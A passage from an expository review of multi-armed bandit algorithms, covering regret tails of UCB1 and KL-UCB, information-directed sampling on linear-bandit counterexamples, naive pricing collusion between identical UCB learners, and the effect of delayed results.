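UCB1's bonus is too cautious in the worked choice. B's score of 1.47 is higher than any reward B could give. At $t = 110$, for a given number of trials, the chance that an option's true mean lies above its score is at most one in 146 million, which is far more protection than one choice needs.

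KL-UCB, one of the rules that Fan and Glynn study, avoids this waste by using the exact form of the rewards. For rewards of 0 or 1, an option's score is the highest success rate $z$ for which

$$n\left[\bar{x}\ln\frac{\bar{x}}{z} + (1-\bar{x})\ln\frac{1-\bar{x}}{1-z}\right] \le \ln t.$$

The bracket measures how badly a success rate of $z$ fits the results so far. In the worked example, A now scores 0.74 and B 0.89. The learner still chooses B, but A has the higher score again after 27 more trials instead of 48. In the long run, KL-UCB's average regret matches the Lai–Robbins lower bound, so no rule that does well on every problem can have lower average regret.

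### Rare runs with very large losses

A low average can hide a few terrible runs. Fan and Glynn prove that for rules that meet the floor, the chance of a large loss falls slowly as the loss grows. With bell-shaped noise, and for most other continuous rewards,

$$P(\text{regret} > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

in long runs, for $x$ up to a fixed fraction of $T$. The sign $\approx$ means that the power of $x$ is right, though the probability itself may differ by a smaller factor. Very roughly, one run in 10,000 loses more than 10,000. This is a *heavy tail*: a loss ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. Average regret still grows like $\ln T$, but the average of its square grows almost in proportion to $T$.

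The cause is early bad luck for the best option. Suppose A, with a true success rate of 0.6, fails on each of its first $m$ trials. Under KL-UCB its score is then $1 - t^{-1/m}$. B's score settles near 0.5, and A's doesn't reach that level until $t$ is about $2^m$. Ten failures in a row therefore keep the learner almost entirely on B until about round 1,000, and 20 failures keep it there until about round one million. The chance of $m$ failures is $0.4^m = (2^m)^{-1.32}$, so the chance of losing about $x$ rounds to B is roughly $x^{-1.32}$. Fan and Glynn's theorem gives the same exponent for these two options.

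The learner makes the same mistake as the greedy learner here, but eventually corrects it. A lucky run for B can't do as much harm. About 20 bad trials of A can keep the learner on B for a million rounds, but for good luck with B to do the same, B's average would have to stay too high through nearly a million trials. The learner is also much less likely to get stuck on the third-best option, because both better options would have to start badly.

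For success-or-failure rewards like these, the tail is lighter than $1/x$, and the danger may be small in practice. A fails twenty times in a row in about one run in 91 million. The tail's exponent approaches −1 as the two options get closer in value, but each mistake then loses less reward.

A larger bonus gives much more protection. With UCB1, A would have to fail about 110 times in a row, rather than 20, to keep the learner on B until round one million. Fan and Glynn's results imply that the tail of UCB1's regret distribution is no heavier than about $x^{-4}$. In the long run UCB1 explores about four times as much as the floor, which looks wasteful on average, but the extra exploration also makes very bad runs far rarer.

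Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend these results to rewards whose distribution has no known formula. They prove that a version of KL-UCB suited to such rewards has a tail no heavier than about $1/x$ if the rewards lie in a known range. They find the exact power when rewards can take only a known, finite set of values, such as ratings from one to five stars. For other rewards in a known range, they don't know how much lighter than $1/x$ the tail is.

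How much a heavy tail matters depends on who bears the loss. A website that runs thousands of small tests can absorb one bad run. Panda and Agrawal point to clinical trials, where a single bad run could give many patients the inferior treatment.

### When the designer misjudges the noise

The heavy tail matters more in practice when the designer's assumptions are slightly wrong. Fan and Glynn consider a rule tuned for bell-shaped noise with variance $\sigma^2$ when the true variance is $\sigma_0^2$. The chance of a loss above $x$ is then about $x^{-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}$. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, this chance is about $1/\sqrt{x}$, so roughly one run in 100 loses more than 10,000. Average regret then grows at least about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $\ln T$. On the commuter's roads, this error would mean assuming a standard deviation of 8 minutes when the true figure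 was 11.3.

Rewards that come in streaks have a similar effect. In one of Fan and Glynn's examples, the best option succeeds 80 per cent of the time overall and the next best 70 per cent. If the best option's results are independent, the power is −1.34. If instead it succeeds 85 per cent of the time after a success and 60 per cent after a failure, its overall rate is still 80 per cent, but the power becomes −0.76. Average regret then grows as a power of time, even though the designer's model of each individual reward is correct.

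Fan and Glynn's remedy is to increase exploration by a chosen factor $1+b$, which means replacing $\ln t$ in the KL-UCB formula with about $(1+b)\ln t$. For bell-shaped noise, this multiplies the bonus by $\sqrt{1+b}$. The tail of the regret distribution then falls at least as fast as $x^{-(1+b)}$, and average regret remains logarithmic if the true variance is up to $1+b$ times the assumed one. In their simulations of 7,000 rounds, with $b$ between 0 and 0.75, the tails fell at close to the predicted rates.

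Average regret also rises by the factor $1+b$. With $b = 1$ the learner loses twice as much on average, but the chance of losing more than 10,000 falls from roughly one in 10,000 to roughly one in 100 million. Fan and Glynn prove that any rule whose regret has a tail this light on every problem must explore at least $1+b$ times as much as the Lai–Robbins lower bound. Doubling a logarithmic loss seems reasonable when the designer has only a rough idea of the noise.

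### Giving up logarithmic regret

No choice of $b$ makes very bad runs exponentially rare. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, prove that every rule with logarithmic regret on every problem keeps a chance of a loss proportional to $T$ that falls only as a power of $T$. This includes Thompson sampling in its usual forms. They propose a different bonus,

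$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\eta\,T\ln T}}{n},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise and $\eta$ is a constant that the designer sets. This bonus is much larger than the usual one when $n$ is small, so a few early failures can't push the best option aside. It also shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The chance of a loss proportional to $T$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-k\sqrt{T}}$ for some constant $k$. In the worst case over all gaps, average regret is still at most of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$, as it is for UCB1.

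On easier problems, this bonus wastes many trials on the worse option. With means of 0.6 and 0.5, a million rounds, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\eta = 4$, it would give that option about 36,000 trials if the averages stayed at their true values, whereas UCB1 would give it 2,500.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues compared the two kinds of bonus over 500 rounds, using two options with mean rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 and a noise standard deviation of 1. Always taking the better option would earn 400 on average. They ran each bonus 5,000 times at each of four sizes. At the smallest size, the usual bonus earned 350 on average, but many runs earned only about 100, the average for always taking the worse option. The new bonus earned 393 on average at its smallest size, and almost none of its runs earned so little. The usual bonus did best at its largest size, earning 390 on average. Even the largest size was smaller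 than the theory recommends for this much noise, so the test mainly shows the danger of setting the usual bonus too small.

The new bonus can also be too large. With four options whose means were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, it earned 371 at its smallest size but only 310 at its largest. The usual bonus earned 339 at its smallest and 369 at its largest.

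## Three options that share information: the rule drops the one worth trying

UCB1's guarantee applies to independent options, where trying one teaches the learner nothing about the others. But options often share information. A doctor who sees how one drug works, for example, also learns something about a second drug with the same active ingredient. The best source of information may be an option the learner already knows is bad, like the slow hill road from which the commuter can see the other two roads. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, built a problem with three options in which an optimistic learner stops trying such an option far too early.

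### A linear bandit

In a *linear bandit*, each option is a short list of known numbers, called features, and the option's average reward is a weighted sum of its features. The learner doesn't know the weights, which are the same for every option. With two features, an option $(a_1, a_2)$ has an average reward of $a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights. Each reward also includes bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1. Because the options share the weights, trying one can improve the estimates for the others.

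The three options are

$$e_1 = (1, 0), \qquad e_2 = (0, 1), \qquad x = (1-\varepsilon,\; 8\alpha\varepsilon).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number and $\alpha$ sets the size of the learner's bonus. The true weights are $(1, 0)$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the options look like this:

| Option | Features | Average reward | Loss per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
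| $e_2$ | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| $x$ | (0.9999, 0.0016) | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

A few trials are enough to see that $e_2$ is bad. Telling whether $e_1$ or $x$ is better is much harder. The learner takes $e_1$ in nearly every round, so it soon knows $\theta_1$ almost exactly. With $\theta_1 = 1$, $x$ has a higher average reward than $e_1$ only if $0.0016\,\theta_2$ is more than 0.0001, which means $\theta_2$ must be above 1/16. Trials of $e_2$ would show whether it is, because the average reward of $e_2$ is exactly $\theta_2$. Trials of $e_1$ give no information about $\theta_2$, and trials of $x$ give very little, because $x$ multiplies $\theta_2$ by 0.0016.

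### The cheapest way to find out

The Lai–Robbins floor for bell-shaped noise uses $I = \Delta^2/2\sigma^2$, the average evidence from one trial. In a linear bandit, $\Delta$ becomes the difference between an option's average reward under the true weights and its average reward under the rival weights that the learner must rule out. The closest rival weights here are $(1, 1/16)$, under which $x$ and $e_1$ have the same average reward.

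For $e_2$, the difference is 1/16, so one trial provides $(1/16)^2/2 = 1/512$ of a unit of evidence. For $x$, the difference is $0.0016/16 = 0.0001$, so one trial provides $0.0001^2/2$, or five billionths of a unit. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that any rule that does well on every linear bandit must, in a long run of $n$ rounds, collect about $\log n$ units (the logarithm is natural throughout). If $m_2$ and $m_x$ are the numbers of trials of $e_2$ and $x$, this means

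$$\frac{m_2}{512} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,m_x \;\ge\; \log n.$$

A learner that relies on $e_2$ needs $512\log n$ trials and loses 1 on each, so its regret is $512\log n$. A learner that relies on $x$ loses only 0.0001 on each trial but needs $(2/\varepsilon^2)\log n$ of them, or 200 million times $\log n$, so its regret is $20{,}000\log n$. The best possible regret is therefore $512\log n$, which agrees with the paper's general formula, $128\alpha^2\log n$.

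### Why the optimistic learner stops too soon

An optimistic learner in a linear bandit keeps a set of weights that are still plausible given its data. It scores each option by the highest average reward the option would have under any of those weights. After $m$ trials of $e_2$, the bonus for $e_2$ is at most $\sqrt{\alpha\log n/m}$. For $\alpha = 2$, this bound has the same form as UCB1's bonus.

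Suppose the true weights are in the plausible set, as they are with high probability. The estimate for $e_2$ is then at most one bonus above its true value of 0, so its score is at most two bonuses. The score of $e_1$ is at least its true value of 1. The learner can therefore take $e_2$ only while

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\log n}{m}} \ge 1, \qquad\text{that is, while}\qquad m \le 4\alpha\log n.$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the limit is $8\log n$ trials. That is plenty to show that $e_2$ is not the best option, but only 1/64 of the $512\log n$ trials needed to determine whether $x$ is.

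The other 63/64 of the evidence has to come from $x$. This takes $(63/64)(2/\varepsilon^2)\log n$ trials, or about 197 million times $\log n$, for a loss of about $19{,}690\log n$. With at most $8\log n$ more for $e_2$, the total is roughly $19{,}700\log n$, about 38 times the best possible regret. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the ratio grows without limit, because the learner's loss grows like $2/\varepsilon$ while the best possible regret stays at $512\log n$.

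Without $e_2$, the best possible regret would be $20{,}000\log n$. The optimistic learner has this very good test but does hardly better than a learner without it.

For this particular $x$, a large enough bonus would make the learner try $e_2$ often enough. But Lattimore and Szepesvári make the second feature of $x$ depend on $\alpha$, so for every bonus size there is an $x$ on which the rule fails. In general, the learner needs to try $e_2$ $128\alpha^2\log n$ times but does so at most $4\alpha\log n$ times, so the shortfall grows with $\alpha$.

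Choosing at random among plausible options doesn't help either. Thompson sampling takes $e_2$ only when its random draw puts $\theta_2$ above $\theta_1$, which means above about 1. In the version that Lattimore and Szepesvári consider, the draws of $\theta_2$ have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{\alpha/m}$ after $m$ trials of $e_2$. Once $m$ reaches $4\log n$, with $\alpha = 2$ and estimates close to the truth, the chance of such a draw is below $1/n$. The learner would then expect to take $e_2$ less than once more in the whole run. (The paper argues this case more briefly than the optimistic one.)

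Both methods fail because they choose only options that might be the best. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a robot that has to deliver a package in an unfamiliar building. Under Thompson sampling, the robot uses every trip to try another office that might be the right one, and never looks for a directory.

### Loss per unit of information

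*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2017) proposes a rule under which a learner can choose an option it knows to be bad. For each option $a$, the learner uses its current beliefs to calculate the expected loss $\Delta(a)$ from taking the option now and the information gain $g(a)$, which is how much it expects the result to reduce its uncertainty about which option is best. It measures that uncertainty by *entropy*, $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that option $i$ is the best. Entropy is zero when the learner is certain and about 6.6 bits when 100 options are equally likely to be the best.

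*Information-directed sampling* then chooses the probabilities $\pi$ of taking each option so as to minimise

$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)},$$

where $\Delta(\pi)$ and $g(\pi)$ are the averages of the two numbers under $\pi$. Russo and Van Roy prove that the learner never needs to randomise between more than two options.

One of their examples, which they call somewhat contrived, has a revealing option that no upper confidence bound rule would ever select. One of 100 numbered boxes always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one. An extra option pays 1/2 divided by the number of the good box, so a payment of 0.01 means that the good box is number 50.

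The extra option never pays more than 1/2, while any unopened box might pay 1. An optimistic learner therefore opens boxes one at a time, and so does Thompson sampling. On average they open 49.5 empty boxes first and lose 1 on each. The ratio leads to a different choice:

| First choice | Expected loss | Information gain | Loss squared per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one box | 0.990 | 0.08 bits | 12.1 |
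| The extra option | 0.974 | 6.64 bits | 0.14 |

The learner takes the extra option once, losing less than 1, and opens the right box from then on. With 1,000 boxes, the optimistic learner's expected loss would be ten times as large, but the loss under information-directed sampling would still be less than 1.

This is good evidence against optimism but weaker evidence for the ratio. A purely greedy learner with the same beliefs would also take the extra option first, because its expected reward is 0.026 and a box's is 0.01.

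Another example removes that shortcut. A learner has one unit of money per round to divide among 1,024 projects, exactly one of which returns whatever it receives. Spreading the money evenly over any set of the remaining projects gives the same expected return, so a greedy learner has no reason to prefer one set to another. An optimistic learner puts everything on one project at a time, because that is the only way it could get the whole unit back, and it takes about 500 rounds on average to find the right project. Information-directed sampling spreads the money over half of the remaining projects each round, checks whether anything comes back, and finds the right one in ten rounds.

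The rule counts only information about which option is best. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes information as a means to reward, whose benefit the learner must weigh against what it gives up to get it. Russo and Van Roy show what can happen when a learner values other information too. Suppose a shop can display any selection of its products, and the customer buys a favourite from those on display. Displaying everything is always best, so there is nothing to learn about which display to choose. But a learner that gets a bonus for any information about the customer's tastes may go on to hide the favourite to find out what the customer likes second best.

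### Why the loss is squared

Suppose the current favourite has a small expected loss $\delta$ and reveals nothing, while an informative option loses $D$ more and reveals $I$. If the learner takes the informative option with probability $p$, the ratio is

$$\frac{(\delta + pD)^2}{pI},$$

which is smallest at $p = \delta/D$ (or at $p = 1$ if $\delta$ exceeds $D$). So the learner explores less as it becomes more confident that the favourite is the best option. Without the square, the ratio would equal $\delta/(pI) + D/I$, which is smallest at $p = 1$, and the learner would keep exploring for as long as any doubt remained.

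Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, study the rule on problems small enough to compare it with the exact solution. In one, a gambler knows that two coins have opposite biases but not which coin is the good one. Tossing either coin is equally informative, so minimising the ratio means choosing greedily, and total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. In the other, one coin is fair and the second has a bias of known size but unknown direction, so only the second is informative. A greedy gambler who thinks the biased coin is probably unfavourable plays the fair coin for ever and learns nothing. Information-directed sampling keeps some probability of playing the biased coin, and its regret grows logarithmically, as the Lai–Robbins lower bound would suggest.

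### Results on ordinary problems

Russo and Van Roy also ran simulations on problems without a specially built revealing option. In one, with ten independent options that paid 0 or 1, average regret after 1,000 rounds was 18.0 for information-directed sampling, 22.8 for Bayes UCB, 28.1 for Thompson sampling and 130.7 for UCB1. Bayes UCB is an optimistic rule that takes its upper bound from the learner's beliefs. The table gives results for a linear bandit with 30 options and five features, over 2,000 runs. These results use a version of information-directed sampling that is easier to compute and measures information by how much an option's expected reward depends on which option is best.

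| Rule | Average regret | Regret exceeded in 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Information-directed sampling | 29.2 | 67.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 38.0 | 67.5 |
| Optimistic rule, bonus set by theory | 58.7 | 82.7 |
| Bayes UCB | 32.9 | 58.4 |
| Optimistic rule, bonus tuned on this test | 29.1 | 59.9 |

The tuned optimistic rule did as well on average and had fewer very bad runs. Tuning it required trying many bonus sizes on the test problem, which nobody could do in a real application with a single run. Even so, most of the advantage over optimism in this test came from the size of the bonus, not from any ability to pick out revealing options.

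A recent application shows the trade-off more directly. *Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design* (2026) compares ways of choosing one design in a sequence. At the step where the methods differed, minimising immediate regret lost 0.54 on average, information-directed sampling 0.65, and choosing purely for information 1.19. At the next step the losses were 0.66, 0.11 and 0.09, in the same order. Information-directed sampling lost slightly more than minimising immediate regret at the first step but much less at the second, and it had the lowest total loss of the three.

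Information-directed sampling can also miss a revealing option when its first trial reveals nothing, because the ratio counts only the information from the next observation. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) describes a problem in which two trials of a certain option reveal the best one, but the first trial alone reveals nothing. A learner that maximises the information from its next observation never makes that first trial. The paper makes this point about a variant of information-directed sampling that ignores loss, but the standard version has the same weakness, because a trial that incurs loss and reveals nothing can only worsen the ratio.

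### A version that solves the three-option problem

Russo and Van Roy's guarantee limits regret averaged over the learner's prior beliefs. It doesn't establish that the rule reaches the best possible regret on a particular problem, such as the one with $e_1$, $e_2$ and $x$. Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling*, prove that a modified version, which needs no prior, does reach it. This version measures information by how much a trial would help rule out weights under which some option other than the current favourite is best. When the evidence against all such weights is strong enough, the learner takes the favourite.

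In a long run, this version divides its exploration between the favourite and the option with the lowest loss per unit of evidence. The figures for the three-option problem show why it chooses correctly:

$$e_2:\;\; \frac{1}{1/512} = 512, \qquad\qquad x:\;\; \frac{0.0001}{0.0001^2/2} = 20{,}000.$$

So the learner keeps taking $e_2$ now and then, long after it knows that $e_2$ is a bad option.

Kirschner and colleagues tested the method on a milder form of the example, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $x = (0.99, 0.02)$ and a noise variance of 0.1. Getting all the evidence from $x$ then takes about $2{,}000\log n$ trials, or about 28,000 in a run of a million rounds, so the run is long enough for the effect to appear. Their method reached the best possible rate of loss after about 100,000 rounds and had significantly lower regret than an optimistic rule by the end of the run. On randomly generated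 sets of six options, however, it did about as well as the optimistic rule or slightly worse.

The proof applies only when there is a single best option and the method discards the data from rounds in which it takes the favourite. It also neglects terms that are unimportant in the long run but can be exponentially large when the best option is only slightly better than the next, which is when $e_2$ is most useful.

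### The worst case and the short run

Defenders of optimism can point out that it is close to optimal in the worst case. For a linear bandit with $d$ features, the best-known optimistic rules keep regret within about $d\sqrt{n}\log n$ whatever the weights are, and Kirschner and colleagues note that no rule can beat this by more than a logarithmic factor when there are very many options. The bound also holds in the three-option problem, where each trial of $x$ loses only 0.0001. Over a million rounds, the optimistic learner loses at most 100 on $x$ and about 110 on $e_2$.

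This limits the damage, but it does not show that the learner uses its information well. Comparing worst-case guarantees means comparing rules on the hardest problems, which may have no option that reveals a lot for little lost reward. On an easier problem that has one, two rules with the same guarantee can perform very differently. For example, the general limits Russo and Van Roy prove for information-directed sampling are the same as those for Thompson sampling, even though Thompson sampling opens the hundred boxes one by one.

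The other reply is that the three-option result is about the very long run, and this reply is strong for the numbers used here. The optimistic learner needs about 197 million times $\log n$ trials of $x$ to finish its comparison, which takes more than four billion rounds, so the figure of $19{,}700\log n$ does not apply to shorter runs. In a run of a million rounds, spending $512\log n$ trials on $e_2$ would be a mistake, because it would lose about 7,100 to avoid a loss of at most 100. Until about round 92 million, even a learner that took $x$ in every remaining round would lose less than it would by running those trials. Over a trillion rounds, however, the best possible regret is about 14,000 and the optimistic learner's is about 544,000.

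Lattimore and Szepesvári accept that guarantees for finite runs would be better, but defend long-run analysis because it has often helped find them. Their own algorithm, a strategy they describe as "extraordinarily naive", shows how much long-run and finite-run performance can differ. It tries a few options about $\sqrt{\log n}$ times each, estimates all the gaps from those trials, and then follows the plan with the least regret for those estimates. If later data contradict the estimates, it discards everything and switches to UCB. In a run of a trillion rounds, the opening phase has six trials per option. The standard error for $\theta_2$ would then be about 0.4, but the learner needs to know whether $\theta_2$ is above 0.06.

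But the objection doesn't depend on very long runs. The optimistic learner opens its 49.5 empty boxes within the first hundred rounds, and a busy website could reach the million rounds in the test by Kirschner and colleagues. How soon the problem appears depends on how informative the neglected option is and how much is lost by trying it. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, so little is at stake that almost nobody would encounter the difference.

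### The cost of measuring information

An optimistic rule requires an estimate and a bonus for each option. Information-directed sampling also requires calculating how the result for one option would change the learner's beliefs about all the others. When Russo and Van Roy timed both on ten independent options, information-directed sampling took 11 milliseconds per decision and UCB1, an optimistic rule, took 0.008. With 70 options, the times were 186 and 0.005 milliseconds. In a linear bandit with 100 options and 30 features, information-directed sampling took 80 milliseconds, about 600 times as long as an optimistic rule.

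A fifth of a second hardly matters in a clinical trial or an engineering design, but it may rule the method out for a web service that makes thousands of decisions a second. Part of the computation is comparing options in pairs, and a hundred options make 4,950 pairs. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026), which applies the method to systems of causes and effects, still makes these comparisons at every step. Kirschner and colleagues compare only the current favourite with each of the other options, and their guarantees still hold, so computing time is no longer much of an objection in linear problems.

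The harder requirement is a model of how the options are related. In the three-option problem, the learner knows from the start that rewards are a weighted sum of two features, and in the box problem it knows exactly what each reward from the extra option would mean. With a wrong model, it could give up reward on trials that reveal nothing useful. In large problems such as video games, nobody can write down the relations, so a neural network has to learn them. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* suggests prompting language models to score each action's expected loss and information gain, but those scores may be inaccurate.

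Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the first version that could handle large problems. They trained an ensemble of ten Q-value estimators, and took the average of their estimates, $\mu$, and the spread, $\sigma$. An action's estimated loss is the highest plausible value of any action minus the lowest plausible value of the action in question:

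$$\hat\Delta(s,a) = \max_{a'}\left[\mu(s,a') + \lambda\sigma(s,a')\right] - \left[\mu(s,a) - \lambda\sigma(s,a)\right].$$

The constant $\lambda$ plays the same part as $\beta$ in the optimistic rule. The information gain is

$$I(s,a) = \log\left(1 + \frac{\sigma(s,a)^2}{\rho(s,a)^2}\right),$$

where $\rho^2$ measures how much the total reward after the action varies by chance. The program takes the action with the smallest $\hat\Delta^2/I$. An uncertain action with very noisy results therefore looks less attractive than an equally uncertain one with steady results, because each trial of it teaches less. Neither the usual optimistic bonus nor Thompson sampling makes this distinction.

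Nikolov and colleagues tested two forms of the method on 55 Atari games, with scores scaled so that 100 per cent is a human player's level. The form that treats noise as constant had a median score of 187 per cent, compared with 139 per cent for an earlier program that used the same network but explored by a kind of Thompson sampling. Some of that difference may come from the training procedure, which the researchers also changed slightly. The form that estimates noise separately for each action had a median score of 253 per cent. It took its noise estimates from C51, which explores by epsilon-greedy choice and had a median score of 178 per cent.

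These gains don't solve the three-option problem. Like the optimistic bonus, the spread $\sigma(s,a)$ measures only uncertainty about an action's own value. If every member of the ensemble gives an action a similarly low value, its information gain is close to zero and its ratio is very large, however much the action would reveal about the alternatives. To make the method computationally feasible for neural networks, Nikolov and colleagues dropped the part that would have kept $e_2$ in use.

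## Learners that choose identically: batches, logged data and competing sellers

Apart from ties, an optimistic rule is deterministic. Two learners with the same record make the same choice, and a single learner repeats its choice until its record changes, even if another option scores almost as high. This does no harm when expected rewards are fixed and results are immediate, as UCB1's guarantee requires. But a shop that sets prices this way may get its sales figures late, and what a price earns depends on what competitors charge. For that reason, *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes UCB as misspecified for price competition.

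### Two shops in step

Suppose two shops sell the same product, and each uses UCB1 to choose a high or a low price every day. Each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. A shop earns 1 more by charging the low price, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both charge the high price than if both charge the low one. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each shop's program receives only that shop's own prices and earnings.

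Both programs try the high price first and earn 3, then try the low price and earn 1. Their records are now identical, so they choose the same price on the third day and every day after.

| Price | Average in each shop's record | Earnings if the other shop charges the high price |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Low | 1 | 4 |

Both programs keep exploring. With earnings divided by 4 to fit UCB1's range, each charges the low price on about 36 of the first 1,000 days and about 110 of the first million. But they always test the low price on the same days, so every test earns 1. The bonus shrinks as if the estimate were getting more accurate, and neither program learns that undercutting the other shop would earn 4.

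Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Collusion* that this happens with any payoffs of this kind. Their result covers any two identical deterministic learners that try each price at least once and use only the number of trials and the average reward for each price. They call the outcome naive collusion, because the learners reach it without an agreement, threats or any knowledge of each other. They count a game as collusive if, from some point on, both learners estimate that the high price is worth more.

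The mistake comes from how often the prices match. Let $h$ be the share of a shop's high-price days on which the other shop also charged the high price, and $l$ the corresponding share for the low price. The shop's average is then $3h$ for the high price and $4 - 3l$ for the low one, so the high price looks better when

$$h + l > \tfrac{4}{3}.$$

When the two shops always choose the same price, the sum is 2. When their prices are unrelated, the sum is 1, and the low price correctly looks better.

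Each program fails at its task because it never learns that undercutting the other shop would earn more. The shops still benefit at their customers' expense, because they earn 3 a day instead of the 1 they would earn if both programs learned to undercut.

### How much symmetry it takes

Breaking ties at random does little to prevent this. Suppose the first shop happens to start with the high price and the second with the low one, so they earn 0 and 4. The next day each tries its other price and the results are reversed. Both records now show 0 for the high price and 4 for the low, so the shops are in step again. The low price looks much better at first, but each matching day pulls its average towards 1, and each matching trial of the high price pulls that average towards 3. Douglas and colleagues prove that identical UCB learners still come to prefer the high price if the bonus is large enough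 to make them retry it. (The proof overlooks exact ties after the second round. With these payoffs there can be one after the sixth, when both prices have averaged 2 over three trials.)

Larger differences between the learners make collusion less certain. Douglas and colleagues simulated games of 10,000 rounds with randomly drawn payoffs. When the two UCB learners had bonuses of different sizes, 41.3 per cent of 73,000 games ended in collusion. When the bonuses were equal but one learner had a head start of 1 to 99 rounds, 37.7 per cent of 71,000 games did. Small changes in the payoffs or bonuses could reverse the outcome, with no clear pattern. These results show that collusion doesn't require perfect symmetry between the learners, but the percentages depend on how the researchers drew the payoffs, so they don't indicate how common collusion is in real markets.

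Noise in the rewards also makes the learners choose differently, because it gives them different records. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers choosing among 91 prices from $0.10 to $1.00. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price alone, was $0.40, and the price that maximised their joint profit was $0.80. The table gives typical prices after two million rounds.

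| Largest random error in observed profit | Both sellers use UCB-tuned | Both use epsilon-greedy, $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.47 | $0.42 |
| 1 | $0.64 | $0.41 |
| 0.1 | $0.75 | $0.41 |

Restoring competition takes a lot of noise. The UCB sellers still charged $0.64 when errors could reach 1 in either direction, up to seven times the profit of about 0.14 that each seller earns per round at the competitive price.

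Hansen and colleagues also looked at prices for 830 products on Amazon. Where demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews, the top two sellers' prices tended to move together more and to be higher relative to other sellers' prices. That fits the simulations, but the researchers couldn't see the sellers' algorithms or costs, so the prices are weak evidence that UCB-like rules caused the pattern.

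### Sellers that choose at random

Lasting randomness prevents naive collusion in the two-price game. Douglas and colleagues prove that two epsilon-greedy learners with a fixed $\epsilon$ always end up preferring the low price. They left out Thompson sampling because it needs prior beliefs about the rewards. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024) tested it in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, using five simulated markets with two sellers, 21 prices and 250,000 rounds. Pairs of Thompson sampling learners settled near the competitive price, as did epsilon-greedy pairs. UCB pairs charged more on average, even with random tie-breaking, but their prices moved erratically and varied widely from run to run.

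Mixing algorithms also lowered prices. When a UCB seller faced a seller with a randomised rule, prices ended at or near competitive levels. In markets with ten sellers, prices stayed high only when most of the sellers used UCB. Adding more UCB sellers lowered prices but didn't make them fully competitive, even with ten.

Randomness that fades may not be enough. Suppose two epsilon-greedy shops each reduce $\epsilon$ by a small fixed percentage every day. They soon charge the low price most of the time, and their average earnings from it fall towards 1. Most of their high-price trials happen early, and by Douglas and colleagues' approximation, the other shop also charged the high price in about a quarter of them. The high price therefore looks worth about $3 \times 1/4 = 0.75$, and the shops probably stay with the low one. But if both shops earned only 0.5 when they both charged the low price,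 the high price would look better and both would switch to it, so fierce early competition can lead to collusion later.

Thompson sampling does not guarantee low prices either. In a simulation of an American breakfast cereal market with 24 products, Bichler and colleagues found that about half of the Thompson sampling runs ended with high prices, possibly because learning was too slow.

Prices can also rise when sellers don't choose identically. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) study sellers that start with independent random prices, then repeatedly fit a demand curve to their own sales and charge whatever price looks best. If the starting prices are similar and on the same side of the competitive price, later prices drift in the same direction. Each seller then misjudges the effect of its own price, and final prices are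 above the competitive level. Deterministic choice is therefore only one way competitors' experiments can become correlated, and the more basic fault is that each seller leaves its competitors out of its model.

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) compares the two remedies in a market where demand depends linearly on all sellers' prices. Sellers that ignore their competitors reach competitive prices if they keep varying their prices at random forever, but this permanently reduces their revenue. Sellers that include competitors' prices in their demand models also reach competitive prices, without the permanent loss, but they must observe those prices, which may be costly or impossible.

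### When results arrive late

A single learner can also make the same choice many times over, because every choice it makes before new results arrive is based on the same record. If the navigation service had the commuter's records, the optimistic rule would send all thousand of its drivers down the river road, while Thompson sampling would send only about 250.

Delays are common in advertising. A site chooses an advertisement in a fraction of a second, but *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) reports that about 13 per cent of conversions, such as purchases, could be traced to advertisements shown more than two weeks earlier.

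In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li (2011) measured the effect of delay in a simulation modelled on news recommendation. The learner chose among ten items for a million rounds, and about once every thousand rounds a new item replaced an old one. The table gives average regret over 100 runs.

| Results arrive every | UCB | Thompson sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
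| Round | 24,145 | 9,105 | 2.65 |
| 10 rounds | 25,662 | 9,049 | 2.84 |
| 100 rounds | 37,141 | 11,550 | 3.22 |
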